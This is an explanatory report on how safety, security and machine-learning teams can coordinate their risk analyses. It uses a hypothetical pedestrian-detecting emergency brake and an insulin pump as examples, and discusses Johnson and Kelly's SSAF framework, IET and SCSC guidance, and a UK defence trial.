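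Incident reviews don't settle the matter either, since none has checked incidents against the teams' earlier analyses.

For some of the mechanisms, there is direct evidence of a limited kind:

- **Exclusion.** SMIRK's makers left security out because ISO 21448 does. A real security team might have filled the gap, but the project did not have one.
- **Training data.** SMIRK's published requirements cover the quality of the images but not tampering. This is one research project, and production companies may do better.
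- **One weakness with two ratings.** Pavlitska and colleagues rated late perception as uncontrollable in the HARA and low-risk in the TARA. They did so in a single paper, where a reader could compare the entries.
- **Conflicting fixes.** Design experiments and simulations show that security measures can interfere with timing.

Experimental evidence also supports the idea that a fault and an attack can look the same. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) describes software that checks whether an emergency brake obeys certain rules while it is running. One fault left the speed controller unaware that the car was braking, so it kept applying the throttle. Injecting false messages into the network broke a rule that checks the brake controller's own decisions. A safety engineer who saw only this violation could easily look for a programming mistake instead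 of an intruder.

The remaining mechanisms have been argued for but not observed. Simple arithmetic shows that a failure rate becomes invalid when an attacker chooses the inputs, but none of the studies of practitioners reported a security team using a safety team's figure in this way. SMIRK's two networks learned from the same images, but nobody seems to have tampered with those images to see whether both networks fail together. The danger from the cage's policy of permanent rejection is also inferred from its design. These last two mechanisms would be fairly easy to test, since SMIRK's code and images are public and its cars are simulated.

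## Would a shared vocabulary or a merged team help?

In the imagined review of the emergency brake, differences in wording helped to hide only two of the eight dangers: the altered weights and the striped board. Nobody would have learned from a glossary that a contractor could change the image labels, or that both networks had been trained on the same pictures. Someone who knew those facts had to talk to someone who could see why they mattered.

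A company could give both disciplines one vocabulary and one process, put security inside the safety analysis, or build up security as a discipline of its own. It could also keep the teams separate and require them to exchange information at fixed points.

### One vocabulary and one process

A single team has no handover at which a danger can be overlooked, and Firesmith's common model already provides shared words for most of the concepts. The team would also find conflicts sooner. If the same people required the detector to be ready in one second and chose a signature check that takes two seconds, they would probably notice the conflict before a programmer did.

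Johnson and Kelly reply that industry has not widely adopted any merged method, mainly because such methods ignore how projects actually run. Joint workshops take a lot of time and assume that everyone attending is competent. One established method for evaluating software designs typically takes four days. A small security team can't send people to as many meetings as a large safety team. A single score for accidents and attacks also discards much of what the analysts knew about their own uncertainty.

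Merging the teams doesn't settle who has more authority. Tahara and colleagues report a worry that "security requirements are likely to be buried" where a quality department handles both safety and security.

A shared vocabulary has limits, because some words have two meanings for good reason. In an example about an insulin pump, Johnson keeps a separate definition of "likelihood" for security. A safety engineer may estimate likelihood from the failure records of similar pumps, while a security engineer has to judge whether anyone will try an attack and whether it would do damage. Johnson therefore recommends a joint dictionary with both definitions, as long as everyone understands how they relate. For the brake, an entry for "integrity" could include both the safety and security senses, with a note that the detector's test results are valid only while nobody has altered the weights.

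### Security inside the safety analysis

A safety case for the brake depends on the car containing the detector that the engineers tested. An attacker who changes the detector's weights invalidates the test results. *Security informed safety*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case that ignores attackers "incomplete and unconvincing". Khlaaf similarly makes threat modelling part of a larger hazard assessment.

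This approach asks for the least reorganisation, because safety engineers already have a hazard list, a safety case and usually some authority. Under the British code PAS 11281, they would have to reconsider where the system's boundary lies, which systems could affect safety, who is involved, and whether the design's assumptions are valid, because security can change all of these, according to University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles. The university expects industry to find PAS 11281 challenging. Part of the difficulty is habit, since safety engineers have commonly had explicit instructions to leave out malicious acts, according to *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020) from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body.

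The main objection is that the analysis would leave out losses that injure nobody, even when they lead to injuries later. Johnson imagines an insulin pump that uses machine learning to decide doses. A thief who wants to copy the model repeatedly sends the pump recorded messages to see how it responds, and the patient gets too much insulin as a by-product. An engineer who looked only for people with a reason to hurt patients would not think of the thief.

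Safety teams also need to pass information to security teams. In another of Johnson's examples, a hospital's safety team rates a low battery in an infusion pump as a moderate hazard, so the developers may not have built the battery system to the highest integrity level. Someone who wanted to disrupt the hospital could attack the batteries of many connected pumps at once. The security team could find this weakness in the safety team's list of hazards, but under a method that only brings security into safety, nobody has the job of passing it on.

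### Security as a discipline of its own

Security engineers protect many things that have no bearing on injuries, and some safety habits serve them badly. Safety engineers often treat their protective measures as independent, but IET points out that an attacker may exploit several weaknesses in a sequence designed to defeat each defence as it responds. A second, different component may protect against faults but also give the attacker another way in. Johnson and Kelly argue that simply applying existing safety techniques to security makes security look easier than it is.

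A separate department also has its own budget and route to senior managers. These could matter more than any method at the Japanese suppliers, where it was hard to argue once somebody had raised a safety risk.

But complete separation causes most of the gaps in the brake's two analyses. Johnson is scathing about the belief that if each team follows its own process correctly, the risks between them need no separate attention. Companies appoint a system integrator to manage the interfaces between components, and Johnson thinks assurance needs one too. Without an integrator, teams pass their disagreements up the hierarchy. According to IET, the people responsible for both safety and security are often so senior that they may lack the technical knowledge, or the capacity for detail, to make the teams work together.

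### Separate work with agreed meeting points

Johnson and Kelly designed their Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) as a middle course, which they call independent co-assurance. Each team keeps its own experts, methods and documents, but the teams share specified information at "synchronisation points". One of the Japanese suppliers, company C, had reached a similar view without the framework. It thought separate operations with "connections" between them worked better than forced integration.

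The framework gives both teams' arguments the same structure. Johnson and Kelly took an existing set of principles for software safety and rewrote them for security:

1. Define security requirements that address the software's contribution to the system's vulnerabilities.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into detail.
3. Satisfy the requirements.
4. Identify and mitigate any vulnerabilities that the software's own behaviour introduces.
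5. Establish as much confidence in all this as the software's contribution to risk calls for.

The safety team follows the same principles with hazards in place of vulnerabilities, so each team knows roughly where to look in the other's argument. By applying the fourth principle, the safety team would catch the filter that discards striped images, provided they see the filter. The second principle is hard to apply to a learned component because engineers can break "detect pedestrians" down into requirements for images and tests but can't trace it into the weights.

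Johnson's thesis turns the idea into a procedure with five steps:

1. The two teams, perhaps with software engineers and managers, agree on shared goals, a dictionary and the synchronisation points.
2. Each team plans its own assurance work and records any gaps.
3. Each team builds its own argument and connects its evidence to its claims.
4. The teams link entries in one analysis to entries in the other, and argue that they have dealt with the risks these links reveal.
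5. They update the links and arguments whenever either side learns something new.

The fourth step is the core of the framework. In the insulin-pump example, the safety analysis is a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one. The security analysis is a similar tree of attacks and defences. Both trees contain an entry for malicious commands to the pump, and Johnson links the two entries.

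In October 2016, new weaknesses came to light in the Animas OneTouch Ping pump. It communicated without encryption, and its pairing with the remote control was weak, so an attacker could trigger a dose. A security engineer who added these weaknesses to the attack tree could follow the link to the fault tree, and from there to the safety case's claim that the makers had adequately dealt with excess doses. The safety team would then know which claim to reopen, though not how to fix the pump. In the brake example, a link between the security team's "adversarial patch" and the safety team's "high-contrast backgrounds" would have shown that two minor entries were one serious problem.

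The framework doesn't fix the number of synchronisation points. A security standard for medical devices gives three for the pump, and Johnson treats that number as a minimum. For a European railway-signalling project, Johnson found six. At the first, the two teams agree on goals and terms while the safety team is writing its assurance plan. Later, the safety team tells the security team which assets matter most and what would happen if they were lost. The security team updates the hazard records and supplies evidence that its controls work. Johnson also found seven points in the procedures for investigating an incident, including a joint decision about which parts of the system to examine.

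Teams still have to decide much for themselves. The open questions Johnson (2021) listed in *Rise of the Robots* include when to trigger synchronisation, when to stop analysing and how to make trade-offs.

### Organisational factors in the framework

The quality of a link depends on the judgement of the people who made it. Johnson therefore added a second part to the framework, which covers five influences on the work: concepts, organisational structure, people, process and tools. The teams also have to argue why each technical claim deserves confidence.

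Suppose a safety case uses an analysis to support the claim that an attack cannot delay a safety-related message. Somebody then has to show that the analysts knew enough to do the analysis properly. If the company never employed an expert because of its spending and hiring policy, nobody can show this, however thorough the analysis looks. Most methods for joint analysis do not include hiring decisions, although these may affect the result more than the choice of diagram.

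Johnson discussed these factors with 12 inspectors from Britain's nuclear regulator. They said a safety case usually had a clear owner, but the person carrying out a security plan was often not the person who had written it. At such a site, a synchronisation point might bring the safety team together with someone who could explain the security plan but not change it.

### What the partial evaluation showed

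The inspectors were mostly positive about the framework and liked the idea of regular "touch points". But they warned that the framework depended on how well people communicate and could add too much work to small projects. Some wanted simpler models.

Johnson then used the framework's headings to sort 611 comments from the public review of the IET's code of practice. Risk and trade-offs came up most often, and many commenters asked for a common set of terms. The headings missed a few topics, such as risk appetite, but Johnson could add them without rebuilding the scheme. This shows that the headings are a reasonable checklist, but it provides little evidence about whether the framework makes a product safer.

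The best sign of a practical benefit comes from Johnson's analysis of a hospital infusion pump. Johnson compared published lists of the pump's hazards and threats, using prompts about topics such as timing, recovery and resource use, and found three interactions missing from the published guidance. One was the attack on the batteries. In another, malware blocks access to patients' records, which could turn a moderate hazard into a major one. In the third, wrongly configured sensors wear out the hardware until an alarm fails. However, Johnson both devised and applied the prompts, and the guidance was never presented as complete.

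Two researchers who had not helped to develop the framework also used its links, but Johnson had trained them, and one made links only between security items. In the railway study Johnson worked alone on both the safety and the security side, so nobody had to negotiate. The project's head of safety found the result informative but said that security people needed to be involved. Johnson accepts that the thesis does not confirm its hypothesis that the framework leads to a more robust argument, and that confirming it would take trials on real projects. The evaluation supports the smaller claim that people can use parts of the framework in several industries and that it sometimes reveals something new.

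### Guidance for boards and engineers

The framework has since been used in professional guidance. In March 2025 the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British-based association of practitioners, published *Security Informed Safety*, which builds on the technical principles in IET's code and uses SSAF to structure a "co-assurance case", a joint argument about safety and security. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, in summer 2025 the group behind the guidance was working on how to evaluate risk, while its project to map the terminology of the two fields was "on hold". The page gives no reason, and a lack of volunteers would explain the pause as well as a deliberate decision would. The group still published advice on coordinating safety and security work without first agreeing on a shared vocabulary.

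IET sets out 15 principles and also stops short of recommending complete integration. The first principle makes the organisation's board accountable for both safety and security. The board should set policies for each, and the organisation should have a way to settle conflicts between them. Where the operations director answers for safety and the information technology director for security, IET warns that the information technology director may not realise that the job includes the computers that run physical equipment. It suggests that it may be better to make the operations director responsible for the security of those computers as well. At the brake's manufacturer, one director would then hear about both the striped board and the miss rate.

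The code's eleventh principle is close to the idea behind SSAF. As *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development* (Vankeirsbilck) describes it, teams should identify where their assessments interact, tell each other about those points, and state how confident they are in each result. Teams also have to keep track of their assumptions. BSI (2025) offers a guide to the assumptions behind combined safety and security work, for use at the start of a project and whenever someone changes the system. The brake's two teams would have needed a record of their assumptions when one of them raised the safety cage's threshold without knowing that the other relied on it.

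### Changes inside a company

Tahara and colleagues propose that a company expand cooperation in three phases:

1. Safety and security staff form a small task force, assess risks at the same time and report directly to management.
2. The safety side, for example the quality department, takes in security, and the company writes common standards and trains people in both subjects.
3. A new unit directly under management sets policy and works with suppliers and outside organisations, while the quality department handles daily operations.

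Top management would have to announce a policy that gives safety and security equal weight and appoint middle managers as coordinators. The first phase is cheap and easy to reverse, which makes it the most attractive. In the second phase, a quality department might bury security requirements, a risk the researchers themselves report. No company had tried the plan when they devised it, and their interviews do not test it.

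A written agreement between the teams would be a smaller step. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker and its supplier already record who does which task and what evidence they will exchange. In *Identification of Interface Related Factors Between Safety Management System and Cybersecurity Management*, Khatun, Wagner and colleagues suggest using the same kind of agreement between a company's own safety and security organisations. They also suggest a common glossary and an office on each side to pass on information. They surveyed 11 people about which management factors matter most, but did not test whether such an agreement prevents mistakes.

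Training people in both fields is hard to arrange. IET considers it uncommon to find all the necessary skills in one person, so it recommends mixed teams for particular tasks. A company might invite a security engineer to a hazard study, or a safety engineer to a security review, which takes a few days and doesn't require anyone to change jobs. But Johnson concedes that even SSAF needs some people who understand both subjects, at least to agree on the dictionary. A sensible programme might therefore teach everyone enough to recognise when to call a colleague, and train a few people to mediate.

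### A British defence trial

Britain's Ministry of Defence has tried a shared tool for security, safety and human factors, the study of how people work with systems. Its research laboratory paid a supplier to adapt an open-source program, then gave the supplier the invented problem of writing user requirements for an app that tracks drone deliveries to soldiers. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) describes the trial and draws five recommendations from it.

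| Recommendation | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Pass on requirements that fall outside the project | The team wrote a rule for the drone to detect false GPS signals, although the project covered only the tracking app |
| When people specify solutions too early, use the occasion to share knowledge | A user requirement demanded a particular type of encryption before anyone had settled the design |
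| Keep records traceable in the same way everywhere | An engineer who could not use the tool supplied material that went straight into the document, where some failures no longer matched the model |
| State which skills the work needs | Security and human-factors experts sometimes understood "risk" differently |
| Build the project team's own checks into the tools | Bad data at one step can affect every later step |

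The ministry addresses these recommendations to the leaders of project teams, requirements managers, assessors and suppliers. Some of the recommendations would apply directly to the brake. A security engineer who notices that a contractor can edit the image labels may find that the servers fall outside the scope of the car's TARA. Under the first recommendation, the engineer would have to send the finding to whoever runs the servers instead of dropping it.

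The fourth recommendation is the most relevant to vocabulary. Although the supplier's team was working on a single set of requirements, even a basic word like "risk" caused confusion. The ministry concludes that a basic awareness of the subjects may be enough to read the requirements, but not to write or check them.

### Where the machine-learning team fits

Most of this guidance focuses on getting safety and security engineers to work together. IET mentions machine learning as one of several technologies that make software less predictable, and the first step of SSAF allows other engineers to take part but doesn't require them. In Johnson's later application of the framework to an autonomous infusion pump, the new attacks include poisoned training data and repeated queries to a model. A safety engineer and a security engineer could discuss both attacks at length and still not know where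 the training data came from.

The machine-learning team therefore has to attend as a full member. For the brake, the meetings might look like this:

| When they meet | Machine-learning team brings | Safety team brings | Security team brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before labelling | Where the images come from and who can edit the labels | The people and scenes that matter most | Limits on access and a log of changes |
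| Before training the safety cage | Which images both networks would share | The errors the cage must catch by itself | Which images an outsider could have altered |
| Before sending out new weights | What has changed since the last version | The tests to repeat | Known patterns to try again |
| After a report of a new pattern | How long retraining will take | What the cars should do meanwhile | How easily others could copy the pattern |

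At the second meeting, the other two teams would learn that both networks were trained on the same images, which they had no way of knowing before. The last meeting would have to cover the period when the old weights are still in use. Somebody must also have the authority to stop a release. If the machine-learning team can ship a detector because it scored highest, the other teams can only give advice.

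These meetings would not make the detector's weights easier to interpret. SSAF links conditions that people can write down, such as a threshold, a shared set of images or a measured miss rate. If no team has noticed that the detector misses people in dark coats, SSAF cannot link that failure to anything.

### Does joint work pay for itself?

Joint work pays for itself in money if it costs less than the late repairs it prevents. Let c be the cost of the joint work and K the cost of repairing a conflict that comes to light late. Let p be the chance of such a conflict when the teams work apart, and q the chance when they work together. The joint work is worth its price if:

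**c < (p − q) × K**

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four meetings about the brake takes six people half a day, and that preparing for them and maintaining the links takes another 18 days of work, for a total of 30 days. If a late conflict means spending 300 days of work on repeating certification tests, the meetings save time on average once they lower the chance of such a conflict by more than ten percentage points. If the conflict could also injure people, a smaller reduction would be enough to justify the meetings.

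There is some evidence about both K and c. At one Japanese supplier, a change after shipment meant repeating expensive certification tests, so K can be large. As for c, Johnson expects more work and more documents, and the nuclear inspectors had the same concern about small projects. The supplier in the defence trial spent only about a week using the tool and produced 16 user requirements, 23 for safety and human factors, and 8 for security. Their coverage of the points the laboratory had listed in advance ranged from complete on organisation to none on military doctrine. The ministry thinks that more access to defence expertise, better time management and better checking would have raised coverage considerably.

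Nobody in these studies measured the benefit, p − q. The ministry expects higher productivity and lower costs, but only one team did the task, so there was nothing to compare it with. Johnson had the same difficulty and compared SSAF with other methods on paper. A manager who has to decide now can at least start with the easiest measures, such as inviting one engineer from each of the other teams to the next hazard study, and record anything those engineers find that the safety team missed.
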